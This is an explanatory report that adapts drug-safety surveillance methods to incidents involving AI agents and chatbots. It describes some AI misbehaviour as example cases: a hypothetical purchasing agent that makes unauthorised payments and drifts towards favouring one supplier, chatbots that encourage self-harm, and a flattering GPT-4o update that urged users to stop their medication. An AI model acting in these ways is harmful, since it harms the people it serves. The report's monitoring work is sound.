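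In tests by Khouri and colleagues, comparing drugs only within their therapeutic area, rather than with the whole database, missed more real reactions and raised more false flags. Cutroneo and colleagues point out that if a cancer drug damages the heart, comparing it with other cancer drugs may hide the damage, because many of them also damage the heart. They recommend starting with the whole database and using narrower comparisons as a check.

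Publicity affects the ratio whenever it draws attention to one event more than others. If a newspaper story prompted another 20 of agent A's customers to report old unauthorised payments, the PRR would jump from 6.6 to about 13. Publicity about a competitor has the opposite effect. If agent B made the news and attracted 2,000 new reports of unauthorised payments, the agents other than A would have 2,300 such reports out of 101,000, or 2.3%, and agent A's PRR would fall to 0.9. Agent A would no longer be flagged, even though its 20 reports would be just as worrying.

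This second effect is *masking*. Liang suspects that statins, which account for a great many reports of muscle breakdown, may be hiding the same harm in other drugs. An analyst can check for masking by removing the dominant product's reports and recalculating. Without agent B's reports, agent A's ratio returns to 6.6. Because of masking, the absence of a flag is weak evidence of safety. A ratio below 1 is also not evidence that a product protects people, since it may only mean that fewer of its users report the event.

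### A checklist for published studies

Anyone can download the FDA's reports, and many researchers have used them to publish disproportionality studies that ignore these limits. *The Reporting of a Disproportionality Analysis for Drug Safety Signal Detection* (Fusaroli, Salvo et al., 2024) cites reviews in which more than 75% of such studies left out details that readers need to understand and repeat them. More than two thirds overstated or misread their own findings, often in the abstract. Some even used reports alone to calculate how common a reaction was.

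Fusaroli's group of 34 experts responded with READUS-PV, a checklist of 32 recommendations under 14 headings, with a shorter list for abstracts. Under the checklist, researchers should name the database, say which products they compared and how they removed duplicates, explain the threshold for a flag, and report every result with its interval. They must also state that the analysis cannot by itself prove a cause or measure how often a harm occurs.

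Poor studies can do damage outside the research literature. In a later commentary, *The reporting of disproportionality analysis in pharmacovigilance*, Fusaroli, Salvo and colleagues (2024) give the example of GLP-1 drugs for diabetes or obesity, where they believe flags for pancreatitis caused unjustified alarm among doctors. A more recent study of the same question, *Pancreatic and biliary safety signals of GLP-1 receptor agonists and tirzepatide*, includes completed READUS-PV checklists. Readers can see, for instance, that it began with 21.6 million FDA records and discarded 3.4 million as duplicates.

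A checklist can make a weak comparison easier to spot but can't strengthen it. *Exploring the complexities of disproportionality analysis in pharmacovigilance*, a reply to the commentary, calls the checklist's value in reducing false positives speculative until someone tests it on real analyses. Liang's paper followed the guideline only in part but lists what is missing.

### When agents share a model

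All these calculations use the other products in the database as a baseline for normal reporting. This works for drugs because most are different substances, so a fault in one is unlikely to appear in thousands of others. But agents sold by different companies may run on the same underlying model, and a fault in that model can appear in all of those agents at once.

Suppose that agent A's unauthorised payments come from its model. Every agent built on this model has the same fault, so payments make up 2% of the reports on each. For agents built on other models the share is 0.3%. Agent A's PRR then depends on how much of the rest of the database comes from agents that share its model:

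| Share of the other agents' reports that come from agents with the same model | Agent A's PRR |
|---|---|
| 0% | 6.6 |
| 20% | 3.1 |
| 40% | 2.0 |
| 60% | 1.5 |
| 80% | 1.2 |
| 100% | 1.0 |

Somewhere above 40%, the ratio drops below 2, and neither agent A nor any other affected agent meets the Evans rule. When every agent shares the model, the database holds 2,000 reports of unauthorised payments, 20 of them about agent A, which is also the expected number. A fault that affects every agent therefore gives the least statistical warning. Shrinkage doesn't help, because there is no shortage of reports.

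The obvious remedy is to count reports by model instead of by product. Drug analysts do something similar when they combine the reports for all brands that contain the same active substance. In the 60% row, the affected agents have 60,400 reports, of which 2% concern payments. The other 39,600 reports come from agents that use other models, and 0.3% of them concern payments, so the PRR for the model is again 6.6.

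Grouping reports by model requires each report to name the model, which a customer often won't know and a company may prefer to keep private. It also requires that other models lack the fault. If developers train their models on similar data with similar methods, competing models could all share a weakness, such as a tendency to take a supplier's friendly tone as a sign of reliability. Grouping by model would then fail in the same way grouping by product did. The analyst would need a comparison rate from outside the database, such as how often human purchasing clerks make the same mistake.

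### Comparing versions, tools, tasks and run lengths

A report on an agent can include many details besides the product's name, and each allows another comparison. The most useful may be between versions of the same agent. Suppose 12 of 2,000 reports on an old version concern unauthorised payments, compared with 45 of 1,500 on the new one. The shares are 0.6% and 3%, so the PRR is 5, regardless of how many other products use the same model.

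This comparison is weak if every customer received the new version on the same day, because a news story that week could explain the difference just as well. A developer can avoid this problem by releasing the new version to a random half of its customers and waiting a month before giving it to the rest, so that both halves are exposed to the same news. Random assignment also prevents a bias that Cutroneo and colleagues describe for drugs, where doctors give the newest medicine to the sickest patients. Customers who chose their own version might similarly give the newest agent their hardest tasks.

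For tools, a useful comparison is between agents that use different payment services. If reports of payment errors cluster around one service and involve several models, the fault probably lies in the service or in the code that connects to it. Comparing agents that can make payments with agents that can't would be pointless, because the second group can't make payment errors. Tan and colleagues call the resulting empty cells "structural zeros", and their example is an oral medicine with a reaction at the injection site.

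Calculating the PRR separately for each type of task, such as purchasing, travel booking and payroll, helps to deal with confounding by indication. If agent A's PRR is high in all three, its mix of work can't be the explanation. If it is high only in payroll, investigators can start by reading the payroll reports.

Run length matters most for slow harms, like the office assistant's growing preference for one supplier. Suppose that 60 of 1,200 reports on agents with more than two months of accumulated notes mention this drift, compared with 30 of 6,000 reports on agents with newer notes. The PRR is 10. This would be a good reason to examine how the notes affect purchasing, but it would not prove that they cause the drift. When an agent has older notes, steel prices have also had more time to rise, and its customers have had more invoices in which to notice a change.

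Each new comparison is also another chance of a false alarm. With 50 kinds of event and 40 groupings by version, tool, task and run length, an analyst would calculate 2,000 ratios. Even if no agent had any fault, about 2.5% of the 95% intervals, or about 50, would lie wholly above 1 by chance and be flagged. Cutroneo and colleagues cite a review of 92 pharmacovigilance studies, most of which did not deal with this problem adequately. Tan and colleagues describe likelihood ratio tests that cover all the events for a product together and keep the overall chance of a false alarm at a chosen level.

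### Shared terms, and uses so far

Splitting one event between two terms distorts all of these ratios. Suppose agent A's developer files 16 of the 20 unauthorised payments under "exceeded instructions", while everyone else uses "unauthorised payment". Agent A then has four payment reports and a PRR of 1.3. A developer could do this deliberately, and it would be hard to prove.

AI has no equivalent of the medical dictionary that drug regulators share. Sidhu and colleagues found several competing ways to classify AI incidents, some by cause and some by harm. The AI Incident Database hosts several of these but has applied none to all its entries. The researchers also warn that categories go out of date, since a scheme based on the technology of ten years ago would now put most incidents under "other". Replacing the scheme would fix this but make old and new reports hard to compare. Drug regulators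 can use a slowly changing dictionary because the human body doesn't change between editions.

The result of a disproportionality analysis also depends on the open question of how to count a widespread harm. If a model makes the same mistake for 500 customers, its developer might file a single report, while a competitor whose agent makes the same mistake files one for each customer. The competitor's agent would then appear to be the one with the problem. The drug rule of one report per patient suggests one report per affected customer, with a common reference number to link them.

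Nobody seems to have published a disproportionality analysis of reports about AI agents. The news-based collections of AI incidents would be poorly suited to one. The FDA's device database, MAUDE, is a more natural place to try the method on AI products, and the READUS-PV checklist is meant to cover device reports as well. But MAUDE's software codes are so vague that a missed tumour and a frozen screen could be counted in the same cell of the table.

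The closest work on AI compares groups of people who use the same system. In *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025) ask whether a group files more reports than expected from its share of the system's users. The comparison involves no rival products, so it doesn't matter whether products share a model. The method needs a database of individual experiences with one system, and Dai and colleagues expressly exclude the collections of publicised accidents.

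They also show how to get from reports to risk with one assumption about reporting. Let μ be a group's share of the reports and μ₀ its share of the users. By Bayes' rule, μ / μ₀ equals the group's rate of reporting divided by the average rate. If the group files at most b times as many reports per actual harm as the average user, its risk relative to the average must be at least

(μ / μ₀) / b

For example, if a group's share of reports is at least 1.75 times its share of users, and it over-reports by no more than 25%, its risk is at least 1.4 times the average. Dai and colleagues designed the test to run while reports are still arriving. They tried it on vaccine side effects and mortgage decisions, where it identified groups already known to suffer more harm, using only a fraction of the data originally used to find them.

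The same test could help the kitchen firm. Suppose that firms with fewer than 50 employees make up 10% of the office assistant's customers but send 25% of the complaints about overpayment. With the same limit on over-reporting, their risk is at least twice the average. The developer could do this calculation now, because it already knows who its customers are. But if all customers overpaid by the same 6% and complained equally often, no group would stand out and the test would not detect the problem.

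## Measuring exposure: how much use lies behind the reports

To detect a harm that affects every user equally, analysts need a rate of harm per unit of exposure, which a database of reports can't supply on its own. Drug companies and regulators can usually estimate exposure, at least roughly. Few usable figures exist for AI agents, and it isn't obvious what to count.

### From sales to patient-years

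Drug-safety analysts often start with sales. Suppose the maker of Mrs Keller's blood-pressure tablet sells 652,000 boxes of 28 tablets in a year. If patients take one tablet a day, that is about 18.25 million days of treatment, or 50,000 patient-years. When doses vary, analysts can divide the total amount sold by the "defined daily dose", the WHO's standard figure for an adult's average daily dose.

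Sales figures include tablets still in warehouses or unused at home, and they don't show who took the rest. Prescription and pharmacy records can add each patient's age, sex and dates of treatment, though a patient who collects a drug may still not take it.

A total in patient-years also doesn't show how long each person took the drug. If 50,000 people take the tablet for a year, or 600,000 people take it for a month, the total is 50,000 patient-years. But a harm that takes six months to develop could appear only in the first group. To look for harms that develop slowly, analysts need to know how many patients reached six months, one year or three years of treatment.

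### Observed and expected cases

Some people who fall ill while using a product would have fallen ill without it. The *background rate* is how often an event occurs in similar people who don't use the product. Multiplying this rate by the exposure gives the expected number of cases, which analysts compare with the number they observe.

Suppose ten million adults receive a new vaccine, and the regulator watches for Guillain-Barré syndrome in the six weeks after each dose. Six weeks for ten million people is about 1.15 million person-years. If 1.5 in every 100,000 adults develop the syndrome each year without the vaccine, about 17 cases would be expected in that time anyway. Forty reports would be more than twice that number and a good reason to investigate. But the syndrome becomes more common with age. If the vaccine went mainly to older people with a background rate of 3 in 100,000, the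 regulator should expect about 35 cases, and forty reports would be only slightly more than expected.

Underreporting can make a harmful product look safe in this comparison. With a background rate of one liver injury per 1,000 patient-years, the regulator should expect 50 injuries among people taking Mrs Keller's tablet. It received only 20 reports, which looks reassuring, but they could represent 200 injuries. A ratio well above 1 is therefore much more informative than a ratio below 1.

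The same method could detect an overpayment that affects all of the office assistant's customers. Suppose 8% of similar firms without an assistant see their supply costs rise at least five percentage points faster than market prices between January and May. Among 1,000 firms with the assistant, we would expect 80 to see such a rise. If their accounts show 600, something is wrong, even if no group of customers stands out. The assistant may not be the cause, since firms that buy one may also be growing or changing what they sell.

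### What to count for an agent

Michael Santoro, a management professor, considers missing exposure figures the most important unsolved measurement problem in AI governance. In *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance* (2026), he treats self-driving cars as the one area that largely avoids the problem, because regulators can count crashes per million miles. In hiring, by contrast, almost every large US company uses software to track applicants, but nobody knows how many hiring decisions AI influences.

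Santoro writes that analysts could measure the use of AI in hospitals by counting model outputs, recommendations to which a clinician responds, or patient visits during which an AI system is running. A single hospital stay can produce hundreds of outputs, so the same injuries would give a much lower rate per output than per visit. He adds that each choice implies a different view of who is responsible.

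There are even more ways to measure how much an agent is used. Suppose the office assistant places 40 harmful orders in one month across all its customers, a rival product places 60, and someone finds them all. The assistant has 1,000 customers who use it all day, as the kitchen firm does. The rival has 4,000 customers who each use it for about ten hours a month, mostly for large purchases.

| Unit of exposure | Assistant's use | Rival's use | Assistant's harmful orders | Rival's harmful orders |
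|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | 1,000 | 4,000 | 40 per 1,000 | 15 per 1,000 |
| Runs | 20,000 | 160,000 | 2 per 1,000 | 0.4 per 1,000 |
| Hours | 160,000 | 40,000 | 0.25 per 1,000 | 1.5 per 1,000 |
| Messages and orders | 4 million | 1.6 million | 10 per million | 38 per million |
| Money spent | £50 million | £100 million | 0.8 per £1 million | 0.6 per £1 million |

The assistant has a higher rate of harm per customer, per run and per pound, while the rival has a higher rate per hour and per message or order. All of these figures are correct. A firm choosing between the two should probably compare harm per message or order, because it would give either product the same work. An insurer that covers existing customers might care more about harm per customer.

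Runs are the least reliable unit because each product divides its work differently. The assistant starts one run each morning, while the rival starts a new one for every ten messages or orders. A developer could lower its rate per run by splitting long runs into short ones. SyFI TraceLab's *How much work does one coding session, and one request, contain?* avoids some of this ambiguity by counting sessions, user requests and individual model calls separately.

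The unit of exposure should generally reflect the opportunity for the particular harm. For mistaken payments, the unit should be the number of payments, because including hours spent reading mail would dilute the rate. For break-ins, it might be the time an agent holds a powerful permission, since an agent with access to a bank account is a risk even on days when it makes no payments.

For the assistant's drift towards one supplier, the natural unit of exposure is a month of continuous memory. As with patient-years, the total isn't enough, and a developer would also need to report how many assistants had reached each number of months.

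### Estimating harm and exposure from public sources

When nobody publishes a rate, researchers can try to estimate one. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring*, by Isaak Mengesha and colleagues, sets out a procedure for judging whether a harm is growing faster than exposure to it.

The analyst begins with a *monitoring question* that specifies who or what is at risk, what exposes them to the harm, which event to count, and over what period. The paper's main example concerns conversations in which US users seek support from a chatbot about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The question is how many of these conversations per calendar year include the chatbot encouraging those thoughts or failing to discourage them.

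Next, the analyst estimates harm and exposure for two periods, using the best evidence available. The procedure has four tiers:

1. Take the figure directly from an authoritative source, such as mandatory crash reports.
2. Combine several partial or indirect sources.
3. Ask experts for a plausible range.
4. Abstain if that range spans more than a factor of 100 or the experts cannot agree.

The weaker of the two estimates determines the confidence in the result. The analyst then compares the trends and assigns one of four trajectories:

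| | Exposure rising | Exposure falling |
|---|---|---|
| **Harm per unit of exposure rising** | Escalating | Concentrating |
| **Harm per unit of exposure falling** | Mitigating | Receding |

If the evidence cannot establish both directions, the question is "unclassifiable".

For the chatbot question, Mengesha and colleagues had to use indirect sources. They began with ChatGPT's weekly users worldwide, assumed that 18% were in the United States, and scaled up using ChatGPT's share of web traffic to AI chatbots. They estimated that weekly US users of all chatbots rose from about 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025. OpenAI had reported that about 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The researchers applied that share to all chatbots and estimated about 4 million such conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.

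To estimate bad responses, they used OpenAI's published tests of its models. They assumed that ChatGPT's default model responded badly in 60% of these conversations until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. The results look very different from the counts in the incident databases:

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant US conversations (estimated) | 4 million | 12 million |
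| Bad responses (estimated) | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Bad responses per relevant conversation | 0.6 | 0.33 |
| Matching entries in the AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 |
| Individual cases in the OECD monitor, after removing duplicates and general articles | 1 | 3 |

The estimates suggest that harm per conversation fell by almost half, while total harm grew by two thirds because many more people used chatbots. The AI Incident Database alone shows a sixfold increase in recorded incidents, which might lead a reader to conclude that chatbots were becoming more dangerous. The databases mostly recorded suicides, other physical harm and the resulting lawsuits, whereas the estimates count harmful responses, most of which would never make the news.

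The most important assumption is that OpenAI's figures hold for other companies, both for the number of relevant conversations and for the quality of the responses. This assumption mattered more by the end of the two years, because OpenAI's share of chatbot use had fallen from about 80% to 60%. But the direction of the result is fairly robust to it. If other companies' chatbots handled a third of the conversations in 2025 and still responded badly 60% of the time, the overall rate of bad responses would have been about 42%, still well below 60%.

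A deeper weakness is that the improvement comes almost entirely from OpenAI's own tests. Mengesha and colleagues calculated harm by multiplying the number of conversations by a failure rate, so dividing that harm by the number of conversations gives back an average of the failure rates. The tests used deliberately challenging conversations, so the true rates may be lower. But safeguards can weaken over very long conversations, such as those in several of the reported suicides. OpenAI published no figures for models before GPT-4o, so the estimate for early 2024 is partly a guess.

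The calculation also assumes that the 0.15% share stayed constant for two years, that web traffic reflects the number of users, and that most people used the default model. It counts some users' conversations twice and misses others. It treats teenagers like adults, although many of the best-known cases involve teenagers, and they are keen users of companion chatbots that agree with them. A separate estimate for teenagers might well differ.

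Mengesha and colleagues gave "Mitigating" a weight of 58.6%, "Unclassifiable" 31.6% and "Escalating" 9.8%. They calculated these weights by simulating many possible values for each estimate, assuming that the harm figures could be wrong by a factor of two and the exposure figures by a factor of 1.5. Harm per conversation fell in about 82% of simulations and rose in about 14%. Because the direction varied between simulations, the method then moved part of the total to "Unclassifiable". The final 58.6% is therefore deliberately cautious, and it depends on error margins that the researchers chose by judgement.

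The procedure works less well for deliberate harms. To calculate how often AI-assisted cyberattacks on large financial firms succeed, for example, an analyst would need to know how many failed, and attackers don't report their failures. Mengesha and colleagues left that question unclassified.

### Checking an incident database against mandatory reports

Self-driving cars offer a rare test of how much an incident database can show without exposure data. California requires companies testing these cars to report collisions within ten days and total mileage every year. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared the collision reports with entries in the AI Incident Database. Three of the researchers, including the database's founder, Sean McGregor, also worked on the chatbot estimates.

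For each source, they assigned every month to one of six phases, borrowed from the way health agencies describe epidemics. The phases run from no evidence of incidents, through rapid expansion, to incidents that are rare and under control. The two sources gave the same phase in 15.3% of months, when chance alone would produce 9.7%. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for none. Here it was

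κ = (0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097) = 0.062

Abraham and colleagues report this figure in the body of the full paper and in their abstract for the ICML machine-learning conference. In the full paper, they say the comparison covers 85 months, but the dates they give, January 2019 to February 2025, span only 74, so the exact percentages may need correcting.

Some disagreement was inevitable because the database had no incidents in 54% of the months, while California had at least one collision every month. Even in the remaining months, the phases matched only about a third of the time. Reporting delays don't explain the mismatch, because shifting one series by up to six months never produced a statistically significant correlation. The database mostly records crashes that journalists found interesting, and these are a poor guide to crashes in general.

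The crash rate per mile can show a different trend from the crash count, if there are enough crashes to measure it. Abraham and colleagues found that the database's monthly incident count stayed flat while the rate per million miles appeared to fall, but a fall of that size could easily be due to chance (p = 0.274). Mengesha and colleagues had more data because they used mandatory federal reports from across the country. Crashes nearly doubled, from 537 in 2024 to 1,021 in 2025, but estimated mileage more than tripled, so the rate fell from about 9.4 to 5.5 crashes per million miles. But they had to estimate the 2025 mileage, partly from milestones that Waymo, the largest operator, had announced on social media.

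Abraham and colleagues argue that expert reading of an incident database can reveal more than a statistical model can. From the entries, they identified three turning points: Waymo's first California incident in 2016, the expansion of its competitor Cruise in 2022, and Cruise's withdrawal in 2023. This is a weak test, because they already knew the companies' history. As they acknowledge, these events also changed how many cars were on the road, which is different from how dangerous each car was.

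They had no mandatory data for deepfakes, so they estimated exposure from the popularity of eight deepfake tools on the code-sharing site GitHub. Adjusted for exposure, the risk appeared to rise in March 2022 and stay high for 43 months, whereas the raw count of incidents did not surge until 2023. A tool's popularity is a very rough guide to how many fakes people make with it, and an even rougher guide to how many people see them.

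### Existing data on the use of agents

According to the *2025 AI Agent Index*, researchers and policymakers know little about how agents are deployed in the real world. Several sources have since provided some information, each using a different unit of measurement.

In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) analysed the use of Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and other office work. In June 2026, fewer than 1% of people with personal OpenAI accounts had used Codex in the previous 28 days, but Codex produced 16.5% of the output tokens (units of text) that personal accounts received from Codex and ChatGPT combined.

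Hours can also be misleading, because one person can run several agents at once. The median OpenAI employee had Codex running for 2.5 hours a day, while those at the 99th percentile logged about 71 agent-hours a day. Typical use outside the company was much lower. OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026) reports more than 5 million weekly users, but that total combines people who ask for one small change with people who supervise a team of agents.

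Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined 998,481 tool calls, in which a model uses software to do something such as edit a file or send a message. About 0.8% appeared to be irreversible. Individual tool calls would be a useful unit of exposure for harms such as mistaken emails, but Anthropic often could not tell whether a call was real or part of a test. It also could not link calls from its business customers' agents into complete sessions, so it could not see patterns that built up over many steps. Agents that take many steps make up a larger share of the sample than of actual deployments.

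Anthropic can follow whole sessions in Claude Code, its own coding agent. A later Anthropic report covers about 400,000 sessions from 235,000 people and gives average use as 20 hours a week. These figures are closer to what a drug-safety analyst would want, but they cover only one product, used mainly for programming.

The UK AI Security Institute studied agents from outside the companies. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) covers 177,436 public tools that connect agents to other software through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol. Tools that let an agent act, rather than only read or analyse, grew from 27% of downloads in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. The institute's summary, also titled *How are AI Agents used?*, gives the starting share as 24% and reports that the number of tool packages able to make payments rose from 46 to more than 1,200 in the year to January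 2026. A regulator could use that kind of increase to decide where to look for new harms.

But downloads are a poor measure of exposure. The download figures cover only 3,854 of the packages, and Stein could not see whether anyone used a tool after downloading it. One download might lead to a million payments or none. Cohere's *Automation's Early Footprint* (2026) found 696,291 public tools in May 2026, but that count measures what developers have made available and omits tools that companies build for their own systems. The kitchen firm's assistant might well use such private tools to place its orders.

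None of these sources shows how many agents have kept the same memory for several months, how much money agents spend, or how many people deal with an agent without having chosen to use one. Agents that run on downloaded models are mostly missing from developers' figures, a gap that Matias and Zhang also noted in incident reporting. The published figures also don't count harms among the same agents over the same period, so an analyst can't combine them with incident reports to calculate a rate of harm.

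Developers could fill part of this gap from records they already hold. Drug companies include estimates of patient exposure in their periodic safety reports to regulators. The maker of the office assistant could likewise report how many assistants were running each month, how many orders they placed and how much they spent, broken down by version and by the age of the notes file. If publishing these figures would reveal too much to competitors, it could send them to a regulator in confidence.

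## Active surveillance and repeated testing as data arrive

Analysts can also look for harms through *active surveillance*, a planned search of existing records or logs that does not depend on anyone sending a report. American medicine invested in it partly because of a vaccine against rotavirus, a virus that causes severe diarrhoea in infants.

The vaccine, RotaShield, reached American clinics in late 1998. By July 1999, VAERS had received 15 reports of intussusception, a dangerous folding of the bowel, and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) recommended suspending vaccination. The manufacturer later withdrew the product. By then more than 500,000 infants had received at least one dose, according to *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems* (Davis, 2013). Formal studies subsequently confirmed a risk of intussusception more than 20 times normal.

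Voluntary reports were enough to stop the use of RotaShield, but they couldn't show how many vaccinated infants had fallen ill or how many would have fallen ill without the vaccine. The CDC and FDA wanted a faster way to find out.

### Searching records without collecting them

The CDC started the Vaccine Safety Datalink in 1990 with four health maintenance organisations. These organisations hold a child's vaccination date and later diagnoses under the same study number, so researchers can connect the two even if no doctor suspected the vaccine. The Datalink now has 13 member sites, 11 of which supply health records, according to CDC's *About the Vaccine Safety Datalink (VSD)*.

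Each organisation keeps its own records and first converts them to a common format, so that the vaccination date, for example, is in the same field everywhere. A coordinating centre then writes one program and sends it to all the organisations. Each runs the program behind its own firewall and returns only the data the study needs. For weekly monitoring, that means five to ten variables, such as the number of children vaccinated and the number later diagnosed with a particular condition, by age and sex. Davis, who helped develop the system, advises against adding more, because extra questions can turn the monitoring into a research project and slow it down.

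The FDA's Sentinel system works in much the same way but also covers drugs. The agency launched the project in 2008 and the full system in 2016, and the system is currently gaining new data on about 138.7 million people, according to the Sentinel Initiative's *What's Happening with Sentinel*. The FDA has no direct access to these people's records. The organisations holding the data run standard queries and usually return only totals, according to the initiative's *Principles & Policies*. More than 120 Sentinel drug studies have contributed to FDA actions or discussions since 2016.

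If Mrs Keller lived in the United States and her insurer took part, the FDA could ask how many people who started her tablet had a liver injury within 90 days. It could then compare that number with the number for a similar tablet. The query would count Mrs Keller even if her doctor never suspected the tablet, as long as the doctor recorded the liver injury.

Health records also have gaps. They may omit a medicine that a patient bought without using insurance. If a vaccination and an allergic reaction have the same date, the record may not show which came first.

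### Why weekly checks raise false alarms

Suppose a vaccine is harmless, and an analyst compares the number of seizures after vaccination with the expected number. If she tests once at the usual 5% significance level, she has a 5% chance of a false alarm. If she tests every week, her overall chance of a false alarm is higher, because a random cluster of seizures could produce a significant result in any of the tests.

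When a two-sided test at the standard 5% level is repeated at equal intervals, the chance of at least one false alarm rises to about 14% after five tests and 32% after 50. It would be 92% after 50 independent tests, but weekly tests are not independent, because each total includes the cases from all earlier weeks.

The analyst could avoid this by testing only once, at the end of the year, but a harmful vaccine would then stay in use months longer than necessary. Kulldorff and Silva (2015), in *Continuous Post-Market Sequential Safety Surveillance with Minimum Events to Signal*, point out that a slight delay in a clinical trial affects relatively few patients. Once a product is in general use, finding a problem a few weeks earlier can spare many people harm.

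### The maximised sequential probability ratio test

The *maximised sequential probability ratio test*, or MaxSPRT, lets analysts check as often as they like. It uses a higher threshold, which they set before surveillance begins, so that a harmless product has only a 5% chance of crossing it at any time during the whole period. For counts of rare events, which follow a Poisson distribution, the test statistic is

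(expected − observed) + observed × ln(observed / expected)

The statistic is zero if there are no more events than expected. Suppose 10 children have had seizures when the analyst expected 4:

(4 − 10) + 10 × ln(10 / 4) = −6 + 9.16 ≈ 3.16

This is the logarithm of a likelihood ratio. Since e^3.16 is about 24, the observed count is about 24 times as likely if the vaccine multiplies the seizure rate by 2.5 as it is if the vaccine has no effect.

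The threshold depends on how long surveillance will last, which analysts measure by the number of events they expect from a harmless product. If they plan to stop at 10 expected events, the published threshold is 3.47, so 10 seizures against 4 expected do not raise a signal. In a single planned test, the same result would be clearly significant, because chance would produce 10 or more events less than 1% of the time.

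With that threshold, a few other results would be:

| Observed | Expected | Ratio | Statistic | Signal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 100 | 3.62 | Yes |
| 5 | 4 | 1.25 | 0.12 | No |
| 10 | 4 | 2.5 | 3.16 | No |
| 11 | 4 | 2.75 | 4.13 | Yes |
| 20 | 8 | 2.5 | 6.33 | Yes |

A single very early case can raise a signal, although it might easily be a coincidence or a coding error. Kulldorff and Silva therefore calculated thresholds for tests that cannot signal until a minimum number of events has occurred. Ruling out early signals allows a lower threshold later without raising the overall false-alarm rate. If the minimum is three events, the threshold falls to 3.06, and 10 seizures against 4 expected are then enough to raise a signal. Analysts must choose the minimum in advance, because choosing it after seeing the 10 seizures would raise the false-alarm rate.

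A modest harm takes much longer to detect than a large one. With surveillance ending at 10 expected events and no minimum, the test would detect a tenfold risk almost every time, on average after about three cases. It would detect a doubling of risk 69% of the time, but a 50% increase only 28% of the time. Extending surveillance to 50 expected events would raise that 28% to 80%.

The Datalink's first method, the ordinary sequential probability ratio test, required analysts to specify in advance how large an increase in risk they were looking for. When Davis and his colleagues tested one new childhood vaccine for a doubling of risk and for a 20% increase, they got opposite answers. For example, if there are 120 cases when 100 were expected, the count fits a 20% increase better than no increase, but fits no increase far better than a doubling. The biostatistician Martin Kulldorff solved this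 problem by having the test use whatever increase best fits the data, which is why his version is called "maximised".

MaxSPRT corrects for repeated testing but not for a wrong expected count. If the analyst should have expected 5 seizures instead of 4, the statistic for 10 seizures drops to 1.93. If 4 was the right expected count but one of the 10 seizures turns out to be a coding error, the statistic drops to 2.30. *Robust Alpha Spending for Unstable Data* adapts the test for cases that later disappear from the data.

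Changes in record-keeping can cause larger errors. When Davis and his colleagues first tested the system on old data, a newer whooping-cough vaccine appeared to cause more seizures than the one it replaced, contrary to earlier trials. Health plans had probably become better at recording seizures over the same years. After the researchers adjusted for this trend, the newer vaccine had the lower risk, as expected.

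### What weekly surveillance has found

The researchers also replayed the RotaShield episode, using old records as if they were arriving weekly. The system found the link with intussusception fairly easily. This was a useful check, but the researchers already knew which vaccine and which condition to examine, and a twentyfold risk is easy to detect.

The Datalink began routine weekly monitoring in 2005 and has since used MaxSPRT to monitor vaccines including the newer rotavirus vaccines. Its clearest success was with a combined vaccine against measles, mumps, rubella and chickenpox. Children who received it were about twice as likely to have a seizure 7 to 10 days later as children who received the chickenpox vaccine as a separate injection. After further analyses confirmed the result, the CDC recommended separate injections for the first dose in young children, unless parents preferred the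 combined one.

In another case, VAERS received a small cluster of reports of Guillain-Barré syndrome after a new meningitis vaccine. The Datalink was already monitoring the vaccine and found no increase in the syndrome, so vaccination continued while researchers planned a larger study. Few people had been vaccinated so far, so this was reassuring but not conclusive.

In both cases, analysts had chosen the conditions to watch before the results came in. Datalink researchers base this choice on trials, published concerns and early reports to VAERS. Active surveillance therefore still relies partly on people noticing something unexpected and reporting it.

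### Testing reports as they arrive

Analysts can also apply repeated tests to spontaneous reports, without access to health records. The test by Dai and colleagues does this to find groups that file more than their share of reports. To calculate a minimum risk for a group, analysts must also assume a limit on its *report-to-incidence ratio*, the number of reports it files per actual harm, as in the overpayment example.

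One version of the test works like a series of bets. Suppose that men aged 18 to 29 make up 10% of vaccinated people, and an analyst wants to know whether they file more than 20% of reports, which is twice their share. She starts with £1 and bets part of her money on each new report. For example, she could bet so that her money grows by 40% when a report concerns a young man and shrinks by 10% when it doesn't. If young men file exactly 20% of reports, her gains and losses balance on average. If they file half, her money grows by about 26% with every two reports and reaches £290 after about 50 reports.

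In a fair game, a player who starts with £1 has at most a 1 in 290 chance of ever reaching £290, however long she plays. She can therefore check her winnings after every report without raising that chance. If she makes separate £1 bets on 29 groups and flags any that reach £290, the chance of any false flag is at most 29 in 290, or 10%. The actual method adjusts the stake as reports arrive, so that the money grows faster when a group is over-represented.

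Dai and colleagues tried this on VAERS reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination. They divided people into 29 groups by age and sex and processed the reports in the order they had arrived. The betting-style test flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 61 reports, on 23 March 2021, and boys aged 12 to 17 after 241 reports, on 8 May. When the researchers looked for groups with more than three times their share of reports, instead of twice, the test flagged young men only slightly later, after 80 reports, on 5 April.

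The main weakness of this replay is that the researchers chose myocarditis with hindsight. They suggest that doctors' case studies from early 2021 could have led someone to focus on it at the time. Monitoring 1,000 conditions in the database instead would have required winnings of £290,000 to keep the same false-alarm rate. In the invented example, that would take about 110 reports instead of 50, so a broader search would be slower but still feasible.

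A broader search would also raise more flags unrelated to the vaccine. Young men are more prone to myocarditis than most people even without a vaccine, so they could be over-represented in myocarditis reports about a harmless vaccine. Someone would have to investigate each of these flags.

Smaller disparities take far more reports to detect. Dai and colleagues also simulated complaints about mortgage refusals, in one case assuming that applicants with healthier finances were more likely to complain. Detecting a group with more than 1.2 times its share of complaints took 638 complaints on average, and raising the threshold to 1.8 times increased that to about 16,400.

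### Complaints about ChatGPT

In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o made ChatGPT excessively flattering. People posted examples of it encouraging users to stop taking their medication and agreeing with conspiracy theories. Users' complaints led OpenAI to reverse the update by 29 April, about a week after its release. In *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026) use the episode to argue for a formal reporting system.

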